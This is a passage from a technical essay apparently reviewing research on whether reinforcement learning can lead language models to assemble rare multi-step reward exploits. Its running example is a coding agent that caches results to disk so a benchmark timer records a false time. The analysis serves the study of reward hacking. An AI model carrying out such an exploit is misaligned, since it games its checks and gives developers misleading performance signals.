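$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}}.$$

With six numbers, the success rate is 51.6% after a correct choice and 50% after a wrong one. With sixty, the difference between the two rates is about $2 \times 10^{-18}$, which is too small to detect with any realistic amount of sampling. Half of all attempts earn a reward, but the rewards contain almost no information about which steps to keep.

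Barzilai and colleagues doubt that reasoning problems often look like this, because a wrong step usually makes a correct answer less likely. An exploit could come closer. If random variation in the timer pushed half of all attempts past the pass mark, the first few steps of the timing exploit would make almost no difference to the reward. Training would then have trouble reinforcing those steps, and a developer reading the scores would have trouble noticing them.

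A third kind of failure occurs when an easier solution earns part of the reward. In the paper's example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits, each of them 1 or 2. The verifier accepts "1, 1" after either prompt, but it accepts "2, 2" only after the prompt 1. Always writing "1, 1" is therefore accepted every time, while always writing "2, 2" is accepted half the time.

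Let $p$ be the probability that the model writes a 1 at each position. If it writes a 1 at one position, it succeeds when the other digit is also a 1, which has probability $p$. If it writes a 2, it succeeds with probability $(1-p)/2$. The task-advantage ratio of writing a 1 is

$$\rho = \frac{2p}{1-p},$$

which is above 1 only if $p$ is above 1/3. The paper proves that, with very large batches, training from a higher starting value leads to a success rate of 100%, while training from a lower one leads to 50% and stays there. A model that starts at $p = 0.3$ has a success rate of 33.5%, which climbs steadily to 50%. The developer sees an improving reward curve while the better solution disappears.

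If we extend the calculation to six digits, with the verifier always accepting six 1s and accepting six 2s half the time, the threshold rises from 0.33 to about 0.47. A longer chain needs a higher probability at each step to compete with a simpler alternative. If direct edits to the function earn a moderate reward, and half-finished versions of the timing exploit earn less, early training should discourage the exploit's steps. The same mechanism can also favour an exploit over honest work. If an exploit works on half of the tasks, training may reinforce it before the model is good enough at the honest method for training to favour that instead.

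The trap depends partly on the theory's simplifying assumption that the probability of a choice at one step doesn't depend on earlier choices. In a language model, each choice depends on everything the model has written so far. Such a model could learn that after a first 1 only another 1 succeeds, and training would then favor starting with a 1 again. But it could learn this only if it still wrote a first 1 often enough while training was making that choice less likely.

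### Easier tasks that teach the parts

A model usually trains on many tasks, and the ones without a loophole can still teach the parts of an exploit. Honest work could teach each step of the timing exploit. A correctly keyed cache gives a real speedup on a benchmark with repeated inputs. Filling the cache at loading time is good engineering for a web service with a slow first request. Saving results to disk helps a command-line tool that starts afresh every time. Reading the timing script and rerunning it help with almost any optimization task.

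If these tasks raised the probability of each of the six steps to 0.9, and the new habits carried over fully to the benchmark with the loophole, the exploit's probability would rise from one in a million to 53%. The model could reach that probability without ever having produced the exploit. If the habits carried over only partly and raised each step's probability to 0.3, the exploit would still be 729 times as likely as before, occurring in about one attempt in 1,400.

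The weak point of this argument is its assumption that a step learned on some tasks carries over to others. The model may learn to add a cache only where inputs repeat, so the step would remain rare on a benchmark that calls the function once per input. Experiments on combining known skills test whether more reliable steps produce new combinations.

Training on shorter tasks first can also bring long chains within reach. In the sixty-step example, training that begins at a step probability of 0.1 has no realistic chance of finding a success. If shorter tasks first raise the probability of those same steps to 0.9, the success rate is 4.6%, and an ordinary group of 16 attempts has about an even chance of containing a success. An audit at the start of a run is therefore of limited value, because samples from the base model don't show what the model may produce after it has learned the parts.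 A developer would have to repeat the audit on later versions.

Length can be an obstacle, because an attempt that ends early can't contain a long chain. If an agent has a 10% chance of stopping after each step, only about 0.2% of its attempts reach a sixtieth step. In *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove that the probability of long outputs falls at least exponentially with length when every token carries some minimum chance of ending the text. Their remedy penalizes a failed attempt if it is shorter than a target, which they set somewhat above the length of the initial model's answer. The penalty works as a curriculum because it favors going further even before the model can solve the problem. They designed it for honest reasoning, but it would give an agent more steps in which to complete any long chain, including an exploit.

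### How training loses a useful part

Training can also make a chain harder to reach than it was for the base model. Asadulaev and colleagues give an example with two partial solutions, A and B, and a combination of the two that the model has not yet produced. Either partial solution alone earns the full reward. At first, the model produces A in 30% of attempts, produces B in 30%, and fails in the rest. After training, it produces A in 90% of attempts, produces B in 5%, and fails in 5%.

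The average reward, the usual measure of training progress, rises from 0.60 to 0.95. But the chance that a batch of twenty attempts contains B at least once falls from 99.9% to 64%, so more than a third of batches lack B, one of the two parts that the combination requires.

This can happen even if B is the better choice. Because probabilities add up to one, an update that makes A more likely takes probability from its alternatives. The paper proves this for a choice between an action that succeeds half the time and one that always succeeds. If a batch contains only the weaker action and some attempts succeed, the update makes the stronger action less likely, although the batch contains no evidence against it. The model can recover the stronger action only by sampling it again.

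In the timing example, a training run might reward faster loops so often that the agent stops saving anything to disk. The exploit would then be rarer than one in a million, even as the agent got better at optimization. A developer couldn't rely on this to block the exploit, because later tasks might reward saving to disk and bring that step back.

### Joining parts from different attempts

Asadulaev and colleagues propose TROPIC, an algorithm that does not have to sample a whole chain in one attempt. For each training problem, it keeps a map of the states that attempts have reached and the steps between them, including steps from failed attempts. It starts some new attempts from promising states on the map instead of from the beginning.

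When one attempt reaches a state from which another attempt succeeded, TROPIC joins the first attempt's steps up to that state to the second attempt's steps after it. It then replays the joined sequence in the environment, checks it with the verifier, and trains the model on sequences that pass. TROPIC ranks them using the probability of the single most likely successful path, whereas ordinary training adds up the probabilities of all successful paths. The best path through a shared state consists of the best way to reach it and the best way to continue from it, so the algorithm can choose the two halves separately.

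The researchers tested TROPIC on four tasks. In Sokoban, the agent pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. In Countdown, it combines numbers to reach a given number. FrozenLake is a small grid with holes to avoid, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Gemma 4 E4B-it, and compared TROPIC with four established methods, including GRPO. The table gives the percentage of 512 new problems that each model solved in a single attempt, averaged over three training runs.

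| Task | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, best established method | Qwen, TROPIC | Gemma, untrained | Gemma, best established method | Gemma, TROPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.9 | 42.2 | 58.4 | 45.5 | 76.6 | 83.1 |
| Countdown | 13.2 | 28.9 | 34.8 | 42.2 | 67.7 | 73.6 |
| FrozenLake | 33.3 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 71.3 | 85.1 | 92.3 |
| WebShop | 22.8 | 58.8 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 76.8 | 81.4 |

The trained models had no access to the map during these tests, so they had retained at least part of what they had learned from the joined solutions.

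Further tests with Qwen on Sokoban suggest that joining is an important cause. Removing it while keeping the algorithm's map and restarts lowered the success rate from 58.4% to 40.8%. With joining but no restarts, the rate was 51.8%. MaxRL, which raises the logarithm of the success rate and doesn't use joining, also improved on the established methods, reaching 51.3%.

The paper also reports that for 31.6% of the training puzzles that TROPIC solved, a joined solution came before any complete success in one attempt. The version without restarts scored 24.7% on the same measure. That seems inconsistent with the definition, because an attempt that starts at the beginning and reaches an accepted ending is already a complete success. The results on new puzzles are stronger evidence.

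### Where joining works

The method needs a deterministic environment with a checkable outcome, and the algorithm must be able to return the environment to an earlier state. It also needs different attempts to pass through the same states, which happens constantly in small environments. A six-by-six Sokoban board has at most 1,260 arrangements of the agent and one box, and a FrozenLake grid has 16 cells.

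Outside the paper's setting, joining would be less powerful than the paper's arithmetic suggests, because the algorithm would have to know which steps to keep. If each of $d$ parts has a probability of about $\rho$ (here a plain probability, not the task-advantage ratio), sampling them together takes about $\rho^{-d}$ attempts, whereas joining needs each part only once. For the timing exploit, this suggests sixty attempts, ten for each of six steps, instead of a million. But suppose there are ten options at each step and every sequence of choices leads to different files. There are then ten states after the first step, a hundred after the second and a million after the sixth. An all-or-nothing reward doesn't indicate which of these states lead to the exploit, so restarts and joining would save little.

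A coding agent's environment meets some of these conditions. Developers can save a sandbox and restore it later, and programs can check the results. However, running times vary between measurements, and two attempts rarely produce identical files. The model's next step also depends on the whole conversation, while TROPIC shows the model only the problem and the current state. Joining would work better for code if the algorithm treated similar files as the same state, but it might then join parts that don't fit.

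None of the four tasks involved a faulty reward, so these experiments don't show that TROPIC assembles exploits. But nothing in the method would prevent it. If the verifier accepted a joined exploit, the algorithm would store it as a solution and train the model on it.

TROPIC's map protects against forgetting by keeping every successful path, but training the model on one problem can still make it less likely to solve another.

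### What the base model has to cover

The results so far concern particular algorithms. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, look for a limit on any algorithm that learns about a language model by sampling from it. They measure the base model's coverage by comparing its probability for each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ with the probability under the best policy, meaning the model that training aims for:

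$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{P_{\text{best}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}.$$

A large $C$ means the base model rarely produces something that the best policy often produces. If the best policy always carried out the timing exploit, but otherwise kept the base model's proportions between different wordings, $C$ would be one million.

They prove that for some tasks, every algorithm of this kind needs a number of samples at least proportional to $C$, up to a ceiling that depends on the penalty for departing from the base model. The proof uses a task with one hidden good response. An algorithm has only three ways to find it: draw about $C$ responses, search through settings of the model's parameters, which takes exponentially long in the number of parameters, or check the reward for a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. Cleverer exploration can greatly reduce the number of rewards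 an algorithm has to look up, but not the number of samples it has to draw.

This result is about the hardest tasks, so it doesn't imply that every one-in-a-million exploit takes a million attempts. In the six-step example with a 0.5 chance of surviving a wrong step, the complete chain is just as rare, but training can begin to learn after a few dozen attempts. The two results are compatible because, in the proof, responses close to the hidden one get no credit.

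Foster and colleagues also show that an algorithm can avoid the limit on some tasks if it can return to any earlier point in a response and continue from there. The computation it needs can then depend on coverage per token instead of coverage of the whole response. For a response of $H$ tokens, the largest ratio for a single token may be no more than 2 while the ratio for the whole response is at least $2^H$. Their analysis also applies to larger steps. In the timing example, the ratio is 10 for each step and a million for the chain.

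The better result requires the ability to go back, and it also assumes that the best policy has a simple mathematical form, in which a limited set of features determines how much to favour each next token. The algorithm can then apply some of what it learns from one partial response to others. This assumption plays a similar role to partial payoff in the theory of Barzilai and colleagues. Without some such structure, going back to an earlier point doesn't reveal how to continue from it. Foster and colleagues regard the algorithm as a proof of concept, and the guaranteed upper bound on the resources it needs depends heavily on quantities other than coverage.

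### Conditions that favour a rare exploit

Training reaches a rare exploit most easily when incomplete versions earn some reward, easier tasks teach its steps, the algorithm can reuse parts of earlier attempts, and training includes very many attempts at tasks with the same loophole. The first three conditions can shorten the search for the timing exploit by orders of magnitude.

| Change to the running example | Average attempts per rewarded attempt |
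|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 |
| Each missing step halves the chance of a reward | 36 |
| Easier tasks raise every step to a probability of 0.3 | 1,400 |
| Easier tasks raise every step to a probability of 0.9 | 2 |
| Attempts start from saved work that includes the first three steps | 1,000 |

Most of the rewarded attempts in the second row contain only part of the exploit, so training still has to progress from those partial attempts to the complete chain. The last row assumes that something has already identified the saved work as useful. In the other rows, a rewarded attempt contains all six steps.

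The expected number of complete chains grows only in proportion to the number of attempts, so more attempts are a weak substitute for the other conditions. If easier tasks raised the probability of every step to 0.3, the expected number in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would rise from about five to almost 3,900. It would still be about four if only one question in a thousand contained the loophole.

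An honest solution that earns a good reward makes training less likely to reach the exploit, especially early on, when half-finished versions of the exploit earn less than it does. This effect weakens if the honest solution stops improving or if the model learns the exploit's steps on other tasks.

Developers can't simply avoid the favourable conditions, because a model also needs them to learn long honest solutions. Rewards for partial progress, easier practice tasks, restarts from saved work and large numbers of attempts can all make a hard task learnable. They can help a model learn a chain of steps whether it solves the task or makes the timer record a false time.

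## Experiments on combining known skills

Training on honest tasks could make the timing exploit common by teaching its steps one at a time, if the model can still carry out each step in the middle of a chain after practising it alone. Several groups have tested this on problems built from small parts that they can train and measure separately, with conflicting results.

A model can improve at a chain of steps by doing each step more reliably or by getting better at joining them, for instance at carrying a result from one step into the next. Suppose a model gets each of two steps right 90% of the time when tested separately, but solves the two-step problem only 10% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would solve 81% of the two-step problems, so most of the difficulty is in joining the steps. If joining stayed as hard as before, raising both steps to 99% would lift the success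 rate only to about 12%. Learning to join the steps could lift it to 81% with no change in either step.

If training only makes individual steps more reliable, a developer can predict exploits by looking for ones made of steps the model practises in training. A general skill of joining steps would also help the model build exploits whose parts come from tasks that training never combined.

All of these experiments reward correct answers, and none is designed to reward an exploit. Their prompts ask for the combined result, so the experiments can show whether training makes rare combinations common, but not how often a model would attempt an exploit.

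### More reliable steps

In their experiments with invented algebra, Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations, then tested them on 800 problems that each required two to five operations in a row. The four algebraic systems included coded directions along a line, the rotor positions of a simplified cipher machine, and a Rubik's Cube. Each of the 12,800 training questions gave two elements and asked for the result of combining them. The models came from the open Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, had 3 to 12 billion parameters, and trained for 100 steps of GRPO.

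If the success rate per operation rises from 0.3 to 0.7, a chain of five succeeds with probability $0.7^5$, or about 0.168, which is 69 times the 0.0024 calculated earlier. To look for this effect, the researchers selected the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts. After training, the success rate was at least 12.5% on 22.6% of these problems, and it averaged about 60% within that group.

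Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because, by their definition, a model lacks a capability if exhaustive sampling finds no solution. But 128 attempts are far from exhaustive. A problem with a success rate of $0.3^5$, as in their five-operation example, yields at least one solution in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time. Their formal cutoff is even looser, since it classes any success rate below about 0.023 as incapability, and a model with that rate succeeds about once in 43 attempts. The timing exploit, with a success rate of one in a million, is about 2,400 times rarer than the five-operation example.

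The improvement is still large. A true success rate above 2.3% would probably have produced a success within 128 attempts, so for most of these problems a rise to 60% is at least a 26-fold increase. More reliable execution of each operation could explain all of it. If errors are independent, raising the reliability of each operation from 47% to 90% raises the success rate on a five-operation problem from 2.3% to about 60%.

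The experiment is weaker as a model of the timing exploit because the average reward on single operations started near zero. The base model apparently couldn't reliably perform the operations in many of the chains, so these chains wouldn't count as compositionally novel. Training also made some operations less reliable, mainly ones that the Llama and Gemma models had already mastered, which made chains that need those operations harder.

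Skills may be easier to combine in programming. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, to write programs that simulate objects bouncing inside a polygon. The training problems came in six sets of 1,000, and each set covered one feature, such as gravity, a moving container or several objects at once. The model earned a reward only if its program passed every test. The researchers then tested the model on pairs of features that had not appeared together in training, such as a moving container with gravity. The share of correct programs on these pairs rose from near zero to 60–70%.

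After training, the model solved 70% to 85% of new problems with a single feature. Multiplying two such rates gives 49% to 72%, so combining the features seems to have added little difficulty. The product is only a rough guide because all the programs use the same collision code, which makes their errors related.

The same model's score stayed near zero on problems with qualitatively different motion, such as those where the starting conditions make an object repeat the same path forever. Training had made the model reliable enough with known features to combine them, but hadn't taught it a different way to solve problems.

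### Choosing a step and carrying it out

In the algebra experiments, the prompt specifies every operation, so a step fails when the model performs it incorrectly. In the timing exploit, the agent can save results to disk but seldom does, so its step probabilities reflect how often it chooses a step more than how well it can perform it.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, studied how training changes such choices. They used arithmetic problems on a small set of numbers with scrambled names. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others for the starting number. Before reinforcement learning, they used supervised fine-tuning to train versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reproduce worked solutions. One version learned to reason forward from the start, one learned to reason backward from the end, and one saw both methods,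 assigned at random.

All three versions were then trained with GRPO on problems of six to nine operations. The version with both methods improved from 47.0% to 95.7%, the forward-only version from 57.0% to 58.3%, and the backward-only version from 24.5% to 50.8%. Most of the gain in the version with both methods came from learning to match the method to the problem, which took about 40 training steps. A smaller part came more slowly, from carrying out the chosen method more accurately. Neither single-method version made progress on problems that called for the other method.

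A step that a model can perform but rarely chooses may therefore quickly become common once choosing it affects the reward. The timing exploit thus looks more reachable than a chain of equally rare steps that the model performs badly. The comparison is limited because the better method here raised the chance of a reward on its own, which no single step of the exploit does under an all-or-nothing reward.

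### Learning to join steps

An experiment meant to show that a model has learned to join steps should start with steps the model already knows. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used functions that transform strings of text. They counted a model as knowing a function if it could work out the output for a given input. After the model had learned $f$ and $g$ separately, they trained it with reinforcement learning on nested problems such as $g(f(x))$, where the output of one function becomes the input of the next.

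The trained model solved combinations of functions that it had not seen together. It also improved on problems that nested more than two functions, although its training problems nested at most two. The skill of combining carried over to a different task, on which the model had received no training in combination. According to Yuan and colleagues, this transfer occurred only if the model already knew the separate skills of the second task. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these gains.

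The transfer is the strongest evidence for a general ability to combine skills, because applying the string functions more reliably wouldn't explain an improvement on a task that uses other skills. The work appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. However, its problems all have the same simple structure. The prompt lists the functions and the model applies them one after another, so it never has to decide which functions would be useful together.

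The number puzzle Countdown requires more of that decision. The player receives several numbers and must use each once to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as $2 \times 2 \times 3 + 4$. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers. The table gives the fraction of new puzzles solved in at least one of 32 attempts.

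| Numbers in the puzzle | In training? | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 5 | No | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 6 | No | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

These are pass@32 scores, so they overstate how reliable the models are on longer puzzles. If all the six-number puzzles were equally hard, a score of 0.41 would mean that 1.6% of single attempts succeed.

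A model may solve a longer puzzle just by repeating a familiar procedure more times, so Park and colleagues ran a second test that kept the length fixed. They removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form $A/B + C$ or a four-number extension of it. The remaining puzzles still gave the model practice with division and addition in other arrangements. The model learned to produce the missing forms and use them correctly, starting with the three-number form and then its extensions.

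The base model wrote expressions of these forms fairly often, but very rarely for the puzzles that needed them, even when the researchers sampled 512 times as many attempts as training used. Training on other combinations made the model write them for those puzzles more often, even though this combination was never rewarded.

The models were much less accurate on some structures than others. In an expression such as $A/(B - C/D)$, the model must write "$A/$" before it has worked out the complicated part that follows. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote a four-number expression with division as the final operation, it was right 61% of the time if the complicated part came last, 77% if that part came first, and 88% if the two sides were balanced. The largest model's figures were 80%, 83% and 91%. Park and colleagues attribute the pattern to the need to commit to a plan early.

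An exploit could be hard to assemble for the same reason if its first step made sense only because of a later one. The timing exploit doesn't have this problem, because the agent has an ordinary reason to take each step and can complete most of the chain without planning ahead.

### Joining whole mathematics problems

*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) chains ordinary mathematics problems together. It names the answer to one problem $X$, replaces a number in a second problem with $Y$, and adds a sentence such as "Y is 6 less than X". The model must solve the first problem to solve the second, and the verifier checks only the final answer.

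Part of their preliminary data suggests that joining two problems lowers accuracy by more than the need to solve both would explain. One 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 81.5% of the separate problems on every attempt, so its average accuracy on them was at least that high. If it solved the two halves of a joined problem independently, and the halves were as easy as the separate problems, joining would lower its accuracy by at most 15 points. The actual drop was 19.7 points. After further reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, the model scored 2.3 points higher on the separate problems and 6.6 points higher on the joined ones. If errors were independent, the gain on joined problems would be about 4 points, so the ordinary training may also have improved joining a little.

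In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues trained four Qwen3 base models on chains of two problems and tested them on chains of three. They trained the comparison models on the original, separate problems.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Accuracy on three-problem chains, separate training | Accuracy on three-problem chains, two-problem training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 46.4% | 73.7% |
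| 14 | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These gains could come from solving each problem more accurately or from getting better at joining the problems together. If errors are independent, a rise in accuracy from 74% to 89% on each problem in the chain would account for the smallest model's improvement. To tell how much of the gain came from better joining, the researchers would have had to test the same component problems separately before and after training.

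In control experiments with 12,000 training prompts, the smallest model averaged 28.1% on six benchmarks after training on separate problems and 30.3% after training on joined problems, where one problem's answer is needed to solve the next. Putting two problems in one prompt without linking them lowered the average to 24.8%. When the problems were linked but the prompt supplied the intermediate value, the average was 28.0%. The benefit thus depended on the model having to find the first answer and use it, not simply on longer prompts.

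Rewarding the final answer also taught the model the intermediate step. During training, the model worked out the first answer more and more often, and only 0.43% of the attempts the researchers analysed reached the right final answer from a wrong intermediate value. The theory of Barzilai and colleagues predicts this when a correct step greatly improves the chance of success.

### When practised parts don't combine

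*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker transfer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on pairs of mathematical skills, with each training problem needing only one skill, and then tested it on problems that needed both. Training improved the separate skills, in one case by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. Accuracy on the combined problems barely changed in most settings, with typical gains of about 6 points or less. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing one skill in those pairs with a related one shrank the gain, and replacing both often removed or reversed it.

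The combined problems were deliberately hard to solve by using one skill after the other. In one example, the model trains on finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and on finding the real roots of a polynomial. The test then asks for the greatest common divisor of $x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1$ and $x^4 - 3x^2 - 4$. The answer is $x^2 + 1$, which has no real roots, so a model that compared the polynomials' real roots would find none in common and could wrongly conclude that they share no factor. Solving the problem requires a method that neither kind of training problem taught.

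*OMEGA* therefore tests something more demanding than chaining known steps. Sun and colleagues use this difference to explain their better results with simulation programs. They argue that a model can combine features in code by merging modules, whereas the mathematics problems require a new strategy. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also used different models and training problems.

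*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, September 2026) directly compared the two kinds of training, using tasks in which a model updates a data structure, such as a list or a search tree, by hand. One version of each model practised single operations, such as inserting a number, and the other practised sequences of operations. Both versions trained for 30 steps of GRPO on structures of size 5 to 10 and were tested on sizes up to 30.

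Training on single operations improved those operations but gave only marginal gains on long sequences of insertions, and little or no gain on sequences that mixed insertions with deletions. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and worked about as well for single operations as training on them directly. The mixed-sequence result held for three models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. A small trial with function calls, in which some requests needed one call and others several, showed the same asymmetry.

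The gap was widest in a task that required splitting an array into parts, processing each part and merging the results. As the arrays grew, the performance of the model version that had practised only the single operations fell quickly to near zero on the full task. Errors in the single operations can't explain this failure, because all versions of the model were close to perfect on them.

He and colleagues give a bound that separates two sources of error. If $\epsilon$ is the model's error rate on the single operations used in training, then a chain of $T$ operations satisfies

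$$P(\text{chain fails}) \le C_T \, \epsilon.$$

The factor $C_T$ measures how much more often some situation arises during the chain than in the single-operation questions. It compares two sets of situations, whereas the coverage that Foster and colleagues define compares two models. $C_T$ is at least $T$, even if the training questions match the chain perfectly. With a 1% error rate and $T = 30$ operations, a perfect match guarantees a failure rate of at most 30%. If one of the situations in the chain is ten times rarer in training than in a perfect match, $C_T$ is 300, and the bound allows the chain to fail every time.

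Their proof includes an extreme case in which a model has to insert the numbers from 1 to $T$ into a list and makes a mistake only on the last insertion. Its error rate is $1/T$ when each insertion is tested separately, which is 3.3% for 30 insertions, but it fails every time it attempts the whole sequence.

When a task has branches, the model also has to decide which operation to do next, and questions about single operations never train that decision. A coding agent almost always faces this kind of choice. Tests that give it one step of an exploit at a time would provide little evidence about whether it would choose the next step unprompted.

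Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that training can fail even when it rewards solving combined problems. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on chains of three to five of their arithmetic problems, in which each answer fed into the next. The model improved substantially if its earlier supervised examples included chains of two. Without those examples, it didn't improve at all, although it had learned to solve the separate problems. They note that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

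### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in whether training rewarded any combined problems and in what the model had to do to combine the parts.

| Experiment | Combined problems in reinforcement learning | What joining required | Clear improvement on new combinations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | None | Passing on a result in a familiar form | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues, simulations | None | Merging features in one program | Yes |
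| Sun and colleagues, *OMEGA* | None | Finding a method that uses both skills | Rarely |
| He and colleagues, single operations | None | Tracking a changing structure | No |
| He and colleagues, sequences | Short sequences | Tracking a changing structure | Yes |
| Yuan and colleagues | Nested functions | Passing on a string | Yes |
| Park and colleagues | Three and four numbers | Choosing and arranging operations | Yes |
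| Xu and colleagues | Two linked problems | Passing on a number | Yes |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Three to five linked problems | Passing on a number | Only with earlier examples |

When training covers only the individual skills, success seems to depend on how closely the intermediate steps of a chain resemble the training questions. In the algebra of Wang and colleagues, each operation produces an element that could have appeared in a training question, so the next operation resembles one the model has practiced. In the data-structure tasks, the model must track a structure that changes with every operation, and the type of operation can change too. The *OMEGA* problems go further, because the separate methods are not enough to solve them.

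The opposite results of the two experiments are compatible, partly because the steps had different room for improvement. In the algebra experiment, the average reward started near zero, so practice could greatly increase the product of the step probabilities, and the result mostly measures the effect of learning the steps. In the hardest data-structure task, the single operations were already nearly perfect, so more practice could barely change that product, and the result mostly measures the difficulty of joining the steps.

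On both counts, the timing exploit is closer to the experiments where the parts combined well. Files carry the results from one step to the next, and a few lines that save a cache to disk fit easily into code that already has a cache. The step probabilities of 0.1 also leave plenty of room for improvement. The main difference is that the agent has to choose each step from many alternatives, which the algebra and simulation problems didn't require.

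The results of Krishnamurthy and colleagues and those of Yuan and colleagues may conflict because their training began with chains of different lengths. The string experiments could reward the model for joining two functions before testing deeper nesting. The arithmetic experiment without earlier supervised examples went straight from separate problems to chains of at least three. If the model almost never completed such a chain, all eight attempts in nearly every group would have failed, leaving it nothing to learn from. Supervised examples with two problems would have provided the missing practice with shorter chains. Starting the arithmetic training with chains of two, without any supervised examples of them, would test this explanation directly.

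The models' earlier experience could also matter. The arithmetic model was small, and its supervised training covered a narrow set of problems. A coding model has seen many programs that combine caches, files and start-up routines, so it would probably begin reinforcement learning with some experience of joining the steps of the timing exploit, much like the arithmetic model that had seen chains of two.

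In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues tested whether intermediate stages help, using puzzles in an invented programming language. Their base model failed one family of puzzles in all 128 attempts, and training that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. After about 100 training steps, they returned to rewarding only complete solutions. The rate of complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit rose a little, but the model never produced a complete solution.

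Another experiment replaced partial credit with easier puzzles. After a set of basic puzzles, the model practised one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. Practising puzzles about recognizing patterns in a sequence, which the target puzzles also required, led to near-complete success on the target puzzles. The success rate stayed low when the model instead practised treating sequences as numbers and comparing them. Easier tasks helped only when they exercised skills the target puzzles required. For the timing exploit, honest work on caches and slow start-up times should therefore do more to help a model find the chain than other programming tasks of the same difficulty.

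## Evidence from long agent tasks

In most experiments on combining skills, the model writes a single answer without interacting with an environment, and then a verifier checks the answer. A long agent task gives the model more chances to make mistakes, but also new information and chances to fix them.

### What interaction adds

An observation can turn an unusual step into an obvious one. In the timing exploit, an agent that has just filled its cache at loading time saves the results to disk with a probability of 0.1. Suppose it instead reruns the timing first, also with a probability of 0.1, and gets an error message because loading took too long. Saving the results is now a natural fix, which the agent might choose with a probability of 0.8. It might then rerun the timing to check the fix, again with a probability of 0.8. Since the first four steps have a joint probability of 0.0001, this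 route has a probability of

$$0.0001 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.0000064.$$

The route takes seven tool calls instead of six, but it is 6.4 times as likely as the direct route because the error message prompts the agent to take a step it would otherwise rarely take.

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, analyse an extreme case in which a solution needs a string of $m$ random bits that only a tool can supply. A model without the tool has to guess the string and succeeds with probability $2^{-m}$, or about one in a million for 20 bits. A model with the tool can get the string in one call. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to use a Python interpreter and compared it with a text-only model on 512 hard mathematics problems, with 256 attempts at each. Of these problems, 15.4% were solved only by the model with the interpreter and 1.8% only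 by the text-only model. This comparison changes the tools and the training together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Doing so would require a base model with the same tools as the trained one.

Interaction also lets an agent repair errors. If a model completes each step with probability $p$ and never repairs a mistake, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$, which is 12% for 20 steps when $p = 0.9$. If it notices every failed step and gets one more try, each step succeeds with probability 0.99, and the chance of completing all 20 rises to 82%. The retries add two turns on average.

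Models don't always recover so well. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total of numbers they looked up in a supplied list. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, the models, including larger ones, made more mistakes on later turns. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this. For the others, one error made the next more likely, so estimating their success on long tasks by multiplying a constant per-step success probability would give too high a figure.

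Finally, some chains need a minimum number of turns. If each turn allows one tool call, no number of five-turn attempts will produce the six-call exploit.

### Counting attempts and turns

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) use a measure that limits both attempts and turns. PASS@($k,T$) is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds when each attempt has at most $T$ turns with the environment. With no turns, it is ordinary pass@k. If the two routes above are the only ways to reach the timing exploit, its PASS@($k,T$) for ten thousand attempts is zero with five turns, about 1% with six and about 7% with seven.

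To estimate the measure for one task, the researchers draw $n$ attempts with a limit of $T$ turns, count the successes $c_T$, and calculate

$$\text{PASS@}(k,T) = 1 - \binom{n-c_T}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all failures.

Zhai and colleagues prove that the measure can't fall as $T$ rises, because an agent can leave extra turns unused. Real agents don't always leave them unused, and on one set of questions the single-attempt success rate of the base model in their study fell from 31.6% with two turns to 18.6% with five. *Long-MDR* (2026), which describes a way to train research agents, reports a similar problem. Early in training, extra tool calls mostly prolonged failed attempts, so the method starts with a low turn limit and raises it as the agent improves.

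### Questions that need two searches

Zhai and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions. The model's only tool was a search that returned the best match among ten paragraphs. Half the questions asked the model to compare two things, which it could look up separately. The other half were "bridge" questions, such as "What nationality is this film's director?", where the model had to find the director's name before it could search for the nationality.

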